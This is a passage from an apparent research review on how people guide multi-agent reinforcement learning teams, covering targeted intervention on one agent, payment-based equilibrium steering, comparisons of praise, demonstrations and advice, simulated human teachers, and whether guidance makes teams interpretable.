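Most of the methods described so far need a person's input to reach every agent, either directly or through a program that divides it up. Targeted intervention instead guides a single agent and relies on the others to adapt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of self-driving cars merging onto a motorway. Instructing every car at once is infeasible, partly because the cars lack a common communication protocol. But if one car is told to slow down at the right moment, the cars around it can adjust.

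In the kitchen, a person could teach just one cook, agent 1, to keep left in the corridor. The other cooks would collide with it unless they kept left too, so they could learn the same rule from their ordinary reward.

### Drawing which decisions depend on which

To analyse when this might work, Liu and colleagues use multi-agent influence diagrams, which Koller and Milch (2001) introduced in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. In Liu and colleagues' version, squares are decisions, diamonds are payoffs and circles are chance events. Arrows into a diamond show what the payoff depends on, and arrows into a square show what information the agent has when it decides.

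Suppose two cooks enter the corridor from opposite ends at once. The diagram has a square for each cook's choice of side and a diamond for each cook's payoff. Arrows run from both squares to both diamonds, because a collision depends on both choices. No arrow joins the squares, because neither cook sees the other's choice before choosing.

A second drawing, the relevance graph, contains only the decisions and links them where one relies on another. Agent 1's decision relies on agent 2's if agent 1 needs to know agent 2's rule for choosing to pick its own best rule. To test for a link, we hold fixed what agent 1 chose and what it knew at the time, then check whether changing agent 2's rule could still change agent 1's payoff. In the corridor, this test finds a link in both directions between the cooks' decisions, so the graph contains a cycle.

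If agent 2 sees which side agent 1 takes before choosing its own, it no longer needs to know agent 1's rule, because it can just take the same side. Agent 1 still needs to know how agent 2 will respond, so we can work out agent 2's best rule first and agent 1's second. Koller and Milch showed that many large games can be split in this way into smaller ones and solved in sequence, which substantially reduces computation.

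Decisions can also depend on each other through information. In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice wants to build a patio with a sea view, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view. She may poison the tree, and Bob may hire a tree doctor. When Alice decides whether to build, she knows whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing. To interpret a visit, she has to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor. If he calls only when the tree looks ill, a visit is evidence that it may die, but if he calls every autumn, a visit is no evidence that the tree was ill.

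### Why a cycle troubles independent learners

When decisions depend on each other in a cycle, none of them can be solved first. Suppose agent 1 keeps left and agent 2 keeps right, so they collide. Either agent could avoid the collision by switching sides alone, but if both switch in the same update, they collide again. Liu and colleagues point out that agents who optimise their decisions separately may then fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, even if they know the whole diagram. Centralised training deals with this by optimising the interdependent decisions together.

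Liu and colleagues argue that guiding one agent removes the cycle in which each agent's decision depends on the other's. In their relevance graphs, an outside signal directs the guided agent, and its teammate's decision depends on the guided agent's but not the reverse. The guided agent can therefore settle on a policy first and its teammate second, which should make the problem easier for independent learners.

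By the dial test, however, the link back to the guided agent disappears only if that agent's payoff no longer depends on its teammate's choice. In a team that shares a task reward, the payoff still depends on that choice, because agent 1 loses time in a collision if agent 2 keeps right. The cycle stops mattering in practice only if the guidance is strong enough to make agent 1 keep left whatever agent 2 does.

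### Adding a decision before the decision

Liu and colleagues call their method pre-strategy intervention. They adapted it from an idea in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which extends influence diagrams to questions about cause and effect. It works as follows:

1. The designer picks one agent and a secondary goal, such as keeping left.
2. The designer adds a new decision to the diagram, with an arrow into that agent's own decision.
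3. A pre-policy makes the new decision. It takes in what the agent observes and a signal that represents the secondary goal, and passes on a list of numbers as guidance.
4. The agent uses this guidance along with its observations when it estimates the value of its actions.
5. The guided agent learns from the task reward plus a reward for the secondary goal. Its teammates learn from the task reward alone.

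The secondary goal serves to choose among equilibria that are equally good for the task. If U_task is the task reward and U_sec the secondary one, the total is U_tot = U_task + U_sec, and *u*\* is the total at the preferred equilibrium. The causal effect of an intervention is

P(U_tot = *u*\* with the intervention) − P(U_tot = *u*\* without it).

Each probability is an average over the equilibria the team might reach, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose unguided cooks settle on keeping left as often as on keeping right, and only keeping left gives the total *u*\*. The second probability is then 0.5. If guidance makes the cooks settle on keeping left 90% of the time, the first probability is 0.9 and the causal effect of the guidance is 0.4. The second probability is the same for every intervention, so the designer only has to maximise the first.

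Liu and colleagues prove that some intervention has the largest possible effect, and that some intervention does no harm. The first result follows from assuming that the probability is a sufficiently well-behaved function on a closed, bounded set of options. The second is trivial because doing nothing counts as an intervention. Neither result shows that the best intervention beats doing nothing, or that learning will find it. In practice, the algorithm trains the networks to maximize total reward, without calculating these probabilities.

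### How large a bonus does it take?

A small example shows what the guidance has to overcome. Two agents choose A or B at the same moment, and each earns 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. A person who prefers A gives agent 1 a bonus of 1 for choosing it. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are then:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
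|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 11, 10 | 1, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The task reward plus the bonus is 11 at (A, A) and 10 at (B, B), so (A, A) now has the best total. But (B, B) is still an equilibrium, because agent 1 would give up 10 points to gain 1 by switching alone. This remains true until the bonus exceeds 10. Above that, agent 1 chooses A whatever its partner does, and agent 2 can earn points only by following. (A potential-based shaping reward could never remove (B, B), since it leaves all the equilibria in place.)

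With a smaller bonus, the result depends on how the agents choose when learning starts. If agent 2 chooses A with probability *q*, then A is worth 10*q* + 1 to agent 1 and B is worth 10(1 − *q*), so agent 1 prefers A when *q* is above 45%, compared with 50% without the bonus. This difference can be enough to steer untrained agents that choose at random. Agent 1 starts to choose A more often, agent 2 finds that A matches more often, and the pair settle on A. But if both already choose B 60% of the time, A is worth 5 to agent 1 and B is worth 6, so the pair settle on B despite the bonus.

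Moving an established pair to (A, A) takes more, and there are three ways to do it. One is centralised training, which can discover that (A, A) has a higher total if both agents try A at the same time often enough. A second is to let agent 2 see agent 1's choice. Agent 2's best response is then to match it, so agent 1 compares 11 with 10 and even a tiny bonus is enough. A third is a temporary bonus of 11, which makes agent 1 switch to A. The team earns no task reward until agent 2 follows. The designer can then remove the bonus, because either agent would lose 10 points by switching away from A on its own.

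A larger team may not follow even then. Suppose three agents earn 10 each only if all three choose the same action. If agent 1 always chooses A and the other two always choose B, everyone earns 0, and neither of the other two gains by switching alone. They have to try A at the same time to learn that it earns them 10.

Liu and colleagues give the example of two companies that share a warehouse. Each earns 9 points if both organise it to save space, and 5 if both concentrate on speed. If only one saves space, it earns 3 and the other earns 6. So if both start by concentrating on speed, guidance must be worth more than 2 points to company A before it will switch to saving space alone. The paper's explanation assumes that guidance has already made saving space A's best choice. Company B then follows, because matching A earns it 9 instead of 6.

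### Guiding one disc or one card player

Liu and colleagues first tested the method in the multi-agent particle environment, where three discs must cover three landmarks without colliding. One disc also received a secondary reward that fell in proportion to its distance from a particular landmark. In another version, its target was the landmark farthest from its two teammates.

They also tested two-player Hanabi, where the guided player received a secondary reward for following one of two human conventions. "5 Save" means giving hints that protect a partner's fives, because the deck has only one five of each colour. "The Chop" means discarding the newest card that no hint has touched, so that discards are predictable. They hand-coded the rewards for these conventions, whereas Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi experiments used written instructions.

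The unguided baselines were standard algorithms, some using independent learning and others centralised training. Liu and colleagues ran five random seeds and plotted the results with 95% confidence intervals. They measured task return by the original reward and compliance by the secondary one.

| Compared with | Task return | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided agents with separate networks | Usually higher with one guided agent | Usually higher with one guided agent |
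| One agent with the secondary reward but no pre-policy | Higher with the pre-policy | Achieved by both |
| Every agent guided by a pre-policy | Similar | Often higher with one guided agent |
| LIIR and LAIES, which give every agent an extra reward but have no secondary goal | Higher with one guided agent | Not a goal of these methods |

In the ablation (second row), an extra reward for one agent was enough to produce compliance, but the agent did the task better when it also had the pre-policy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pre-policy helps the agent stay focused on the task while pursuing the secondary goal. The comparison with LAIES is less informative because Liu and colleagues used only one of its two kinds of extra reward.

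When one agent was guided, independent learners did about as well on the task as algorithms with centralised training. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their analysis of cycles. They also suggest a simpler explanation for the disc task, that teammates can more easily predict a disc that always favours the same landmark. That could help even if the cycle remained.

The guided team's advantage also depended on the baseline. In the second disc task and with The Chop, unguided agents that shared one network often did about as well as the guided team, which used separate networks so that the guidance would change only one agent. When agents can share a network instead, guiding one of them may therefore improve task performance little.

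Guiding every agent worked no better than guiding one. In Hanabi, task returns were broadly similar, but a single guided player often followed its guidance more closely than the average player did when both were guided. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving several agents goals that do not conflict. They do not describe a test that avoids such conflicts by assigning each disc its own landmark.

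### What the compliance scores measure

High compliance in Hanabi is weaker evidence of a shared convention than it seems. For 5 Save, the program subtracts a point if the partner holds a five that no hint has touched and the guided player gives a hint that does not identify it. It subtracts nothing if the player discards or plays a card instead, so a player can get a perfect score without saving any fives. The score also covers only the guided player, so it does not show whether the partner learned to interpret the hints. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat high scores as strong evidence that the agents reached the preferred equilibrium.

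In tests using The Chop, they also added noise to the players' beliefs about the cards. With noise in both training and testing, the guided team kept its advantage. With weaker noise in training only, it still did better on the task, but its compliance fell to about the level of unguided agents with separate networks. With noise in testing only, at a tenth of the strength used in the first test, the guided team had no clear advantage over the best baseline on the task and none in compliance. A team that learns to coordinate around one agent may lose the benefit if conditions change after training.

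The method also improved scores in four-player Hanabi, which had the largest team tested. This is encouraging, but a team of four is still far smaller than the systems in which guiding every agent would be impractical.

### What the designer has to know in advance

The diagram must be accurate enough to show how influence spreads. Drawing one is easy for two cooks in a corridor, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult in realistic settings. For example, if the diagram leaves out a wall that hides agent 1 from agent 3, the designer may expect agent 3 to adapt to behaviour it never sees.

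The team must also be able to achieve the secondary goal while still earning the best possible task return. Keeping left meets this condition because keeping right earns no more. The method's reasoning about equilibria does not cover a request to keep knives out of a crowded corridor if doing so slows deliveries.

Someone also has to choose which agent to guide, and the method does not yet include a rule for this. Liu and colleagues chose one agent by hand and kept it fixed. The most capable agent is not always the best choice. In an experiment with three discs, one of them five times as fast as the other two, guiding one of the slower discs gave a slightly better task return than guiding the fast one, perhaps because the two slower discs had the most trouble coordinating.

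No person took part in any of these experiments. The researchers translated each convention into a reward before training, and a program calculated that reward at every step. The results do not show whether someone could guide one agent as reliably by watching and commenting, or would find this easier than guiding the whole team.

### Leaders in robot swarms

Robot swarms have used leaders for much longer. *Distributed Cohesive Control for Robot Swarms* (2015) describes a single leader as the simplest form of swarm control. Robots pass the leader's velocity from neighbour to neighbour, with a count of how many times it has been passed on. Robots near the leader mainly match its velocity, while those farther away mainly move towards the leader. In *Stochastic Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Swarms* (2016), a controller broadcasts a desired velocity, and the robots that happen to receive it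 become temporary leaders.

In these systems, the robots are designed to follow, whereas agents in a learning team adapt to a guided teammate only if doing so increases their reward. *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to a learning team by testing controllers that have already learned to flock. It chooses two members at random as leaders, sets their velocities equal and makes them ignore the rest. The followers respond with a flocking rule they have already learned, so they don't have to discover that following increases their reward.

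In the simulations of *The impact of different degrees of leadership on collective navigation* (2024), leaders guided a group more successfully when they responded to their followers, as long as members only weakly matched one another's direction. When members matched direction strongly, too much influence from the followers could scatter the whole group. A guided cook that always keeps left, without responding to its teammates, may be easy to predict but bad at avoiding a cook who has not yet adapted.

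A person's attention is also still a limit when they steer a swarm through leaders. *Human-guided Swarms* (2024) notes that steering leaders by remote control can become cumbersome as the swarm grows. Most swarm methods also assume that a person can send commands to at least some members. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) considers groups that can't receive commands, such as schools of fish, and steers them with a separate robot that acts like a sheepdog.

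### Paying learners to change equilibrium

Another line of research studies how a mediator can move learners from a bad equilibrium to a good one by paying them. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the Stag Hunt game. Two players each get 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Hunting is better only if the partner hunts more than two-thirds of the time, so learners that start by choosing at random drift towards gathering.

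The mediator could keep paying each player to hunt indefinitely, but that would be expensive. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how to make the average payment shrink towards zero. It assumes only that the players are no-regret learners, which means that any shortfall between a player's average payoff and what its best fixed strategy would have earned shrinks towards zero over time.

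Their payments work like insurance against a partner choosing B. In the matching game, the mediator offers an agent slightly more than 10 for choosing A if its partner chooses B, but only a tiny amount if both choose A. Choosing A is then always better for the agent. If its partner chooses B, it earns slightly more than the 10 it would get from B, and if its partner chooses A, it earns the usual 10 plus the tiny amount. Once both agents choose A, the mediator pays almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues make this offer to every player, but in the two-agent game, making it only to agent 1 would be enough, since agent 2 would then earn more by choosing A too.

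For payoffs between 0 and 1, let *n* be the number of players, T the number of rounds and R(T) the limit on each player's total regret. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment and the distance from the target behaviour are both at most

2√ε, where ε = 4*n*R(T)/T.

If two players each have total regret of at most √T, this guarantee brings both below 0.1 only after about ten million rounds. Real learners may converge much sooner, because the guarantee covers the worst case and the researchers did not try to make its constants small.

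The total payment still has to grow with the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget works for every group of no-regret learners. Whenever the offers are large enough to break the bad equilibrium, the learners can respond in a way that makes the mediator pay more than half a point in that round. A budget of 100 points therefore covers fewer than 200 such rounds, after which the learners can return to the bad equilibrium permanently.

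Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only what happened, not what the players would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues show that in this case no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every game, but the mediator can still succeed if the limit grows with the length of the interaction.

Huang and colleagues instead assume that the learners update based only on their current policies and rewards. They note that people also tend to rely heavily on recent experience. Their mediator knows the game but not the exact learning rule. It has a list of candidate rules that includes the right one, and practises on simulations of them. It then gets a single attempt with the real agents, using their responses to decide what to pay next. The objective rewards a good final policy and subtracts the total payments.

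*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) notes that most early work on steering assumes the mediator knows what the agents want, and shows how a mediator can learn this by observing how they respond to payments. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines this kind of learning with steering. The mediator sees only each round's final outcome, but its average payments still shrink towards zero.

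In simulated training, rewards are only numbers, so a designer can offer a large bonus without paying for it. The results on payments are mainly useful there for showing how to phase out a bonus as the team adopts the new behaviour, which limits how much the bonus distorts the original task.

Guiding one agent is not always enough to steer the whole team. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a designer who changes some agents' attitudes to risk so that the whole population settles on the better of two equilibria. If the agents' initial attitudes favour the worse equilibrium, the share the designer must change does not shrink to zero as the population grows. If that share were 5%, for example, the designer would have to change 5 agents out of 100 and 500 out of 10,000.

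## Which kinds of human input improve team performance, and how good is the evidence?

Commands, demonstrations, written rules, comments and instructions have each improved the performance of at least one team. Researchers have rarely compared different kinds of input with the same team on the same task, so it is unclear which helps most.

### Praise and demonstrations in one game

Verma and Acar (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, compared two kinds of input in Space Cannons, a game they built for the purpose. Two cannons fire continuously at spaceships descending from the top of the screen, so the agents only have to aim. Destroying a ship takes 160 hits, more than one cannon can usually manage alone. Each agent is an independent Q-learner, and for every ship destroyed it earns

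20 × (its share of the hits) × α, where α = 1 − (the difference between the two shares).

If each agent scores half the hits, α is 1 and each earns 10 points. If one scores three-quarters of the hits, α is 0.5 and the agents earn 7.5 and 2.5 points, half the combined total for the same ship.

In the first experiment, a volunteer watched the game and pressed a key whenever the cannons seemed to cooperate. Each press added 1 point to the reward. The researchers slowed the game to give the volunteer time to react, and paused it for 1.5 seconds after each ship. The volunteer gave feedback during the first 60 of 150 games. Every ten games, the researchers saved a copy of the agents and later trained it further without feedback. This let them measure the effect of 10, 20 and up to 60 games of feedback from a single session.

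After 10 or 20 games of praise, the agents did about as well as agents that had received none. They did better after 30 games, and after 60 their average reward was almost twice as high. These results all come from one session with one person, so they are not independent tests of the amount of praise. Verma and Acar do not say whether the average reward includes the volunteer's own points.

In the second experiment, two volunteers played the game together without talking while a program recorded up to 200,000 steps. The agents learned from the recordings, from their own experience, or from an equal mixture of both. The mixture gave a modest improvement over experience alone, while agents that learned only from the recordings failed to cooperate. Verma and Acar call this inverse reinforcement learning, but their agents applied ordinary Q-learning to the recorded steps and did not infer a reward.

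Praise therefore helped more than demonstrations, but only in large amounts. With 20 games of praise, demonstrations would have helped more. They also took different amounts of work, since one person watched 60 slowed-down games to give praise, while two people recorded demonstrations by playing until the recording was full. The paper doesn't report how long either took.

### The same demonstrations can succeed or fail

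The benefit of demonstrations also depends on the learning algorithm. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave several algorithms the same demonstrations. To collect them, a demonstrator controlled one agent at a time while the other agents followed policies cloned from earlier demonstrations.

The IBMARL method keeps these clones active while the team learns by trial and error. At every step, each agent has two actions to choose from, one from its clone and one from the policy it is learning. Central critics score all the combinations, eight for a team of three, and the team usually carries out one of the best. Training also pulls each learning policy towards its clone, but mainly when the critics score the clones' actions higher. After training, the agents no longer need the clones or the critics.

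In one simulated task, three agents had to lift a beam and carry a package on it to a goal. One algorithm replayed the demonstrations alongside the agents' own experience, much as in Space Cannons, and never succeeded. Given the same demonstrations, IBMARL succeeded in 42% of episodes. In an easier navigation task, replay did slightly better than IBMARL. The gain from demonstrations in Space Cannons may therefore have been modest because of the replay method, rather than because demonstrations themselves help little.

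### How much advice does a team need?

*A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests different amounts of advice in a simulation where drones defend a restricted area. The paper describes three forms of input: actions, rewards and demonstrations. But the learners in the experiment received action advice and reward advice together, so the results do not show which helped.

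The researchers trained the system ten times for each amount of advice and measured how often the defenders won:

- With advice 10% of the time, the drones learned faster and won more often than without any.
- With 20%, they did better still, and the results varied less between training runs.
- With 100%, they only imitated the adviser and did poorly in new situations.

The researchers conclude that the amount should be neither too small nor too large. But they tested nothing between 20% and 100%, so the best amount could be anywhere in that range. The agents at 100% failed much like the Space Cannons agents that learned only from recordings. In both experiments, the agents also needed their own experience.

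The experiment is weak evidence about teamwork because the drones do not learn to coordinate. A fixed rule assigns each drone to the closest attacker, and the learned policy receives only that attacker's position, so it learns to chase a single target. This makes it easy to use the same policy for 50 drones against 100 attackers.

Programs also supplied all the advice during training. One human expert took part in the tests and helped five drones stop an attack that included two decoys. The drones had failed against such an attack without help, but the paper shows only one example of each outcome.

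The drones ran on Cogment, a software platform for connecting people and learning agents. *Human and Multi-Agent Collaboration in a Human-MARL Teaming Framework* (Navidi, Lustigman and colleagues, 2021) claims in its abstract that the platform significantly reduces human effort, but the paper contains no experimental results.

### Written feedback and direct edits

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to correct a team of language-model agents. A planner divides a question among specialists in code, mathematics, search and common sense. Thirteen people repaired faulty plans by writing feedback for the planner or editing a diagram of the plan. The agents did not learn from these corrections.

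Each participant used a basic and an advanced version of the system, in varying order. The advanced version let them direct feedback at part of a plan, and merge or split tasks with the planner's help. The basic version produced slightly better plans, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Written feedback generally took less mental effort, while direct edits matched people's intentions more closely. Most participants used both, typically writing feedback for broad changes and then fixing details by hand. Because they chose their own mixture, the study can't isolate the effect of written feedback or direct edits.

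In a separate test without live users, the researchers gave the planner machine-written feedback on faulty plans for mathematics problems. The team answered 84% of the questions correctly when the planner rewrote the whole plan, but 55% when it turned the feedback into a series of edits. As with demonstrations, the result depended heavily on how the system used the input.

### The evidence, study by study

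In the table, "runs" means separate training runs with different random seeds.

| Study | Kind of input | Agents | Who supplied it | People and runs | Compared with | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siedler and Gemp | Commands | 3 to 6 | Template or language model | No people; 10 runs | No commands | Simulation |
| Hu, Shi and colleagues | Regrouping and commands | 5 to 10 | Live non-experts | Number of people not given | Same agents without help | Simulation |
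| Ji and colleagues | Demonstrations | 2 to 4 | Live person | 1 person | Hand-written rule and copies of it | Simulation and robots |
| Zhang and colleagues | Demonstrations | 2 or 3 | Programs; an author in one task | 1 person; 5 runs | No demonstrations; other uses of the same ones | Simulation |
| Liu, Kato and colleagues | Written rules | 5 to 35 | The researchers | No live input; 3 runs | No rules; random preferences | Simulation |
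| Wang and colleagues | Comments turned into rewards | 3 in the kitchen | People watching videos | Number of people not given; 3 runs | No comments; hand-written reward | Simulation |
| Bui and colleagues | Comparisons | Varies by task | Rule or GPT-4o | No people | Separate reward model | Simulation |
| Hu and Sadigh | Written instruction | 2 | The researchers | 10 people, as partners only | No instruction | Simulation |
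| Yano and colleagues | Instruction to the team | 3 | Program in training; researchers in tests | No outside participants | Other agents given the instruction | Simulation; robot demonstration |
| Liu and colleagues | Extra reward for one agent | 2 to 4 | Hand-written program | No people; 5 runs | No guidance; guidance for all | Simulation |
| Verma and Acar | Praise; demonstrations | 2 | Live volunteers | 1 observer and 2 players; number of runs not given | No human input | Simulation |
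| *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Action and reward advice together | 5 and 50 in the examples | Programs; an expert in tests | 1 person; 10 runs | No advice | Simulation |
| He and colleagues | Written feedback; direct edits | 4 specialists | Live users | 13 people; no training | Basic version of the system | Software |

Only the Space Cannons experiment compares two kinds of human input to a learning team. Among the studies of learning teams that report how many people supplied the input, none used more than three.

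Extra training runs can't make up for having so few people. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between people and 10 points between runs with the same person's input. Five runs with one person's input would then estimate the average across people with a standard error of √(20² + 10²/5), or about 20 points. With one run for each of twenty people, the standard error would fall to √((20² + 10²)/20), or 5 points. Small error margins across five runs show that training is repeatable, but not that another person would get the same result.

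### Why we cannot rank the gains

The size of a gain depends on how much room the task leaves for improvement. In the StarCraft experiments of Hu, Shi and colleagues, human help added 34 percentage points to the win rate on one map and nothing on another, where the agents already won every battle. Relative gains can be even more misleading when the baseline is very low. In the beam-lifting task, agents without demonstrations succeeded about 0.1% of the time, so IBMARL's 42% success rate is a 400-fold improvement. Praise nearly doubled the reward in Space Cannons, but comparing these ratios doesn't show that demonstrations are hundreds of times more useful than praise.

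Comparing a team with a baseline that had no human input shows whether the input helped, but not whether it was a good use of a person's time. Suppose comments and demonstrations each raise a team's score from 30 to 60, but a person spends ten minutes on the comments and three hours on the demonstrations. The comments are the better use of that person's time, even though both methods beat the baseline by the same amount.

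Such a baseline can't even establish that human knowledge caused the gain, as Liu, Kato and colleagues showed by testing random preferences. To find out what the person contributed, researchers also need to test a version of the system that receives uninformative input.

### When a simulated human replaces a person

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves.

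A simulated judge usually prefers whichever run has the higher return, but real people often don't. In the same paper, eight participants frequently gave different ratings to runs with similar returns. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most volunteers saw both returns on screen and still preferred the clip with the lower one, because a high-scoring robot can look clumsy. People's standards also drift during a session, so *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compares a person's scores only within five-second windows.

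Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared simulated labels with labels from a crowd on three tasks for a single simulated body. The simulated labels were a good substitute only in some circumstances, but policies trained on the two kinds of labels could perform similarly even when the labels disagreed. Simulated humans can also be worse teachers than people, as they were in Pac-Man experiments by Cederborg and colleagues. In a team task, a simulated human can judge every agent at every step, which a person can't.

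Zhang and colleagues tested the difference directly in a task where two agents steer a ball through a narrow corridor. They generated 12 demonstrations with a script, and then one of the researchers gave 24 with a gamepad, 13 of which reached the goal. The worst possible return is −200.

| How the algorithm used the demonstrations | Return with the script | Return with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | −137.5 ± 1.8 | −143.4 ± 0.8 |
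| Replay alongside the agents' experience | −85.9 ± 8.1 | −132.9 ± 26.6 |
| Penalty for departing from the demonstrations | −111.2 ± 4.9 | −109.4 ± 6.8 |
| IBMARL | −68.9 ± 0.7 | −87.7 ± 3.2 |

IBMARL came first with both demonstrators. The paper describes the order of the methods as the same for both, but replay had a higher final return than the penalty with the script and a lower one with the human. Replay's results varied enough that this reversal could be chance. Still, testing only with the script could lead to the wrong choice between the two methods for a human demonstrator.

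### Language models as stand-ins for teammates

Language models offer a more flexible kind of simulated human. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tested them in a version of Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid, where catching the stag together earns each hunter 5 points and catching a hare alone earns 1. In an earlier study, 30 people with little knowledge of game theory and a group of expert judges had each chosen a target in 15 layouts. Justus and Baber gave the models the distances to the animals and had them choose targets in the same layouts.

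Agreement with the experts was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, scored 0.60 and 0.58, while the ordinary participants scored only 0.07. By the paper's counts, 53% of the participants' choices matched the experts', compared with 49% expected by chance.

The scores show that the models resembled experts, while the ordinary participants did not. Justus and Baber take the scores as support for using the models in place of people, but a team trained this way may be poorly prepared for a teammate who chases the hare when the stag is the better choice.

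The researchers could make the models more cautious or more daring by adding "You are risk averse" or "You are risk seeking" to the prompt. This produces variety, but the designer has to know in advance how people vary. In a final experiment, they compared the models' paths across the grid with those of ten people and found them similar. They judged the similarity from examples instead of measuring it. They did not train any agents with the simulated teammates. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

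A stronger check would put people and models in the same situations. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had 216 people bargain in groups of three, then repeated their games with language models starting from the same positions. But no group mixed people and models, so the study can't show how well a model would replace one person in a human team.

### What a fair comparison would look like

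*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six types of human input for single agents in one framework, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. A comparable experiment for teams could use the three cooks. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to spend 40 minutes giving commands, demonstrations, right-or-wrong labels, comments or instructions. One more team would learn without input, and another would receive uninformative input, such as comments written about a different team.

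The 40 minutes should include everything the person has to do, such as learning the controls and repeating failed attempts. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), a study of 26 people teaching a robot, measured both total demonstration time and failed attempts. Saving copies of the agents after 10 and 20 minutes, as in Space Cannons, would show whether the best kind of input depends on how much time the person spends.

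Researchers should test every team twice, once while the person can help and once after the person has left, because the benefit of commands may not last. They should also test each kind of input with at least two learning algorithms, tuned with equal effort, because a poor algorithm could make a good input look useless, as replay did in the beam-lifting task.

Task return and compliance need separate scores. To measure compliance, the researchers could ask half of the participants to make the cooks keep left in the corridor and the other half to make them keep right. Neither side gives a higher return, so the share of passes on the requested side would show the person's influence. A second request, to keep knives out of the crowded corridor, would test whether the cooks comply when doing so slows deliveries. Where compliance is harder to count, independent raters could judge the cooks' behaviour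 without knowing which input the cooks had received. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) had people rate on a five-point scale how well an agent's behaviour matched a written specification.

Participants could instead each try several inputs, which would reduce the effect of differences between people. *CooT* (2025) used a similar design, in which 36 people each played Overcooked with four kinds of agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. In a comparison of inputs, though, people would know whether they were speaking or demonstrating, and what they learned about the game with one input might help them with the next.

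With 20 people for each of the five inputs, the experiment would take about 67 hours of participants' time. If scores varied as much as in the earlier example, it could reliably detect a difference between two inputs only if that difference were about 20 points or more. Software such as *NiceWebRL* (2025) and *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) lets people take part through a web browser, which would make it easier to recruit the larger groups needed to detect smaller differences.

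## Does human input make a team easier to understand?

Task return and compliance measure what a team achieved, but not whether a person could have predicted it. Many papers on guided teams also claim that their methods make the agents "interpretable". They use the word for three different things:

- readable input, when a person can see which comment or rule changed which part of the training;
- a readable policy, when a person can predict what the agents will do;
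- readable communication, when a person can understand the messages that the agents send one another.

A team can have one of these without the others. For example, someone may know exactly what they asked three cooks to do but be unable to predict where the cooks will go next.

### A clear reward can train an opaque network

M3HF's input is readable because a person can look up the reward term that each comment produced, such as −d for the red chef's distance d from the onion. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues claim that the method makes the team's cooperation easier to interpret. Their three experimental questions concern the team's return, the effect of poor feedback, and whether a vision-language model can replace the person, but they did not measure whether anyone understood the chefs better.

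The term shows how training scores the cook, not what the cook's network has learned. If the onion's position moves with whoever carries it, a cook that picks up the onion and never lets go keeps d at zero and avoids any penalty from the term. The original reward for chopping and delivering encourages the cook to put the onion down, but the weights of the two terms change after every comment. A person who has read both terms must still watch the cook to find out which habit it has learned. After five comments, each cook may have six terms, so a person would have 18 weights to track across the three cooks.

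Readable input is still useful for checking the input itself. For example, a person could notice that the program had given the onion term to the wrong chef.

Written rules have the same limitation. Anyone can understand "disperse when many agents are crowded together", one of the eight rules that Liu, Kato and colleagues gave their StarCraft units. But a network sets how much each rule counts in each situation, so a reader can't tell from the rules alone what a unit will do.

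An instruction can make a policy easier to predict if training makes the agents follow it closely. In Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi experiment, people paired with an instructed agent scored more than twice as many points on average when they had read its instruction. Hu and Sadigh had checked that the agents followed their instructions. Without such a check, people may rely on an instruction that has no effect on what the trained agent does.

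### Translating the agents' messages

Agents that learn to communicate by trial and error usually invent codes that people can't read. LangGround, a method that Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, introduced, pushes these codes towards English:

1. Language-model agents perform the task using written descriptions of what they observe. A program records their observations, actions and messages.
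2. The learning agents send each other lists of 256 numbers. Training rewards them for the task but adds a penalty of 1 − cos(*c*, *h*), where *c* is an agent's message and *h* is the embedding of the sentence that a language model used in the same situation. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. To translate a message, a program finds the recorded sentence with the most similar embedding.

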